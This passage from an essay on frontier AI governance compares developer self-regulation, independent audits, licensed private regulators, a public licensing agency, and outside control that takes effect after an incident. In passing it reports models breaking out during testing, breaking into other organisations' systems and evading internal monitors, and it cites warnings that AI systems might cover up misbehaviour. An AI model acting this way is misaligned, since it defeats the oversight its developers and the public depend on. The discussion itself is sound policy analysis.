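| White House Accord | An evaluator that the company works with voluntarily | None |

The Commission's power to restrict or recall models applies to those on the European market. It would help little if a model broke out during testing in California, as OpenAI's did in July, because the developer hadn't yet put that model on sale.

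Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits check compliance, so their value will depend on the rules being checked. A developer with vague rules could pass, much as the flawed 737 MAX was certified when the FAA and Boeing followed the established process. AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supported the Illinois bill and argues that a credible audit needs deep access to unpublished information. MINT Research also describes a pilot in which an evaluator kept its test questions hidden from Google, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for the test.

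California can already fine developers under SB 53 for breaking their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine is at most $1 million per violation and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. SB 813 would instead have rewarded developers who held a certificate with some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made the auditors easier to check.

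Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced models, but both institutes rely on developers' cooperation and neither has the power to block a model's release. The executives who signed the White House Accord in September promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. OpenAI presents its evaluators as part of keeping the executives' promise, which ITPro describes as a response to political pressure. Signatories can later drop their evaluators without breaking any law.

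### Who should have the last word

Developers can argue that they should decide because they know their models best. Karnofsky's preferred system of public goals and risk reports comes close to this position, and the companies that signed the Accord have adopted it in practice. A developer can also stop its own work within minutes, without a court order.

But developers know less than this argument implies. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests. One METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring during three weeks in the spring, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October revealed new weaknesses there too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to predict from a test how a model will behave elsewhere. That uncertainty affects everyone,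 but whoever gains most from a release has the strongest incentive to interpret it favourably.

The argument that companies should judge their own AI systems because they know more about them also gets weaker as they give outsiders more access. If six people from METR can see most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, knowledge alone is no longer a reason for the company to interpret the results itself.

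In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators. The government would set the goals and license the regulators, and AI companies would have to buy their services. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts more easily than a civil service can, and would compete to find better tests. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that did poor work.

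Verifiers would also compete for customers, and a developer that failed with one could try another. If each verifier had an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of three would pass it is about 49 per cent. The Indian experiment with pollution auditors suggests assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a central fund. That is harder when there are few verifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both already use METR, and a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a group that nobody could quickly replace. Developers could also release a model without a certificate unless the law forbade it.

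Altman once favoured a public authority, telling American senators in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and take licences away from developers that broke the rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, also discusses licensing and enforcement powers for a public supervisor. Such an agency would own no shares in the developer, could issue binding orders, and would answer to courts and elected officials.

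An outside body that approves AI models would probably be too cautious about some of them, since people would blame it, like the FDA, more for a bad approval than for a needless delay. METR's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that an honest examiner can find a developer's case inadequate even when the model is safe enough. Delay could also help a less careful developer in another country catch up.

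Political control is a more serious objection in the United States. After the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, a President could probably dismiss the agency's heads at will, and so could push them to approve a favoured company's model or hold up a rival's. Governments also have their own uses for AI. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted the industry's turn towards military work, and if a government urgently wanted a model for its armed forces, its agency would face much the same pressure to approve it as NASA faced just before a launch. The danger is smaller if the agency sets thresholds in advance and publishes its reasons, because a sudden exception for one company would then be visible.

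Authority could instead pass to outsiders only after a defined incident, like the contingent control that lenders use. METR took a step in this direction in July by setting out what access outsiders would need to investigate an AI system that had acted against its developers' intentions. A stronger version would also take away the developer's right to lift a halt. If one of its models broke into another organisation's computers, for example, the developer would need an outside body's consent to resume the work. After its models crashed an internal server in July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later without needing outside approval.

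This arrangement would leave careful developers alone most of the time, which limits the harm from excess caution and the opportunities for political interference. But it works only if a small disaster comes before a large one. If only half of all serious flaws cause a minor incident first, the transfer comes too late for the other half.

The developer may also control the evidence that an incident has happened. It could define incidents narrowly, or discourage staff from recording near misses. METR warned in October that AI systems might cover up misbehaviour, and wants companies to protect the tools that record what the systems do as carefully as they protect their security. A break-in at another organisation is a fairly good trigger because the victim can report it, but when a model quietly evades its monitors inside the company, there is no outside victim to do so.

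The outside body would also need staff, tools and access in place before an incident. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI gave them six days on site. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.
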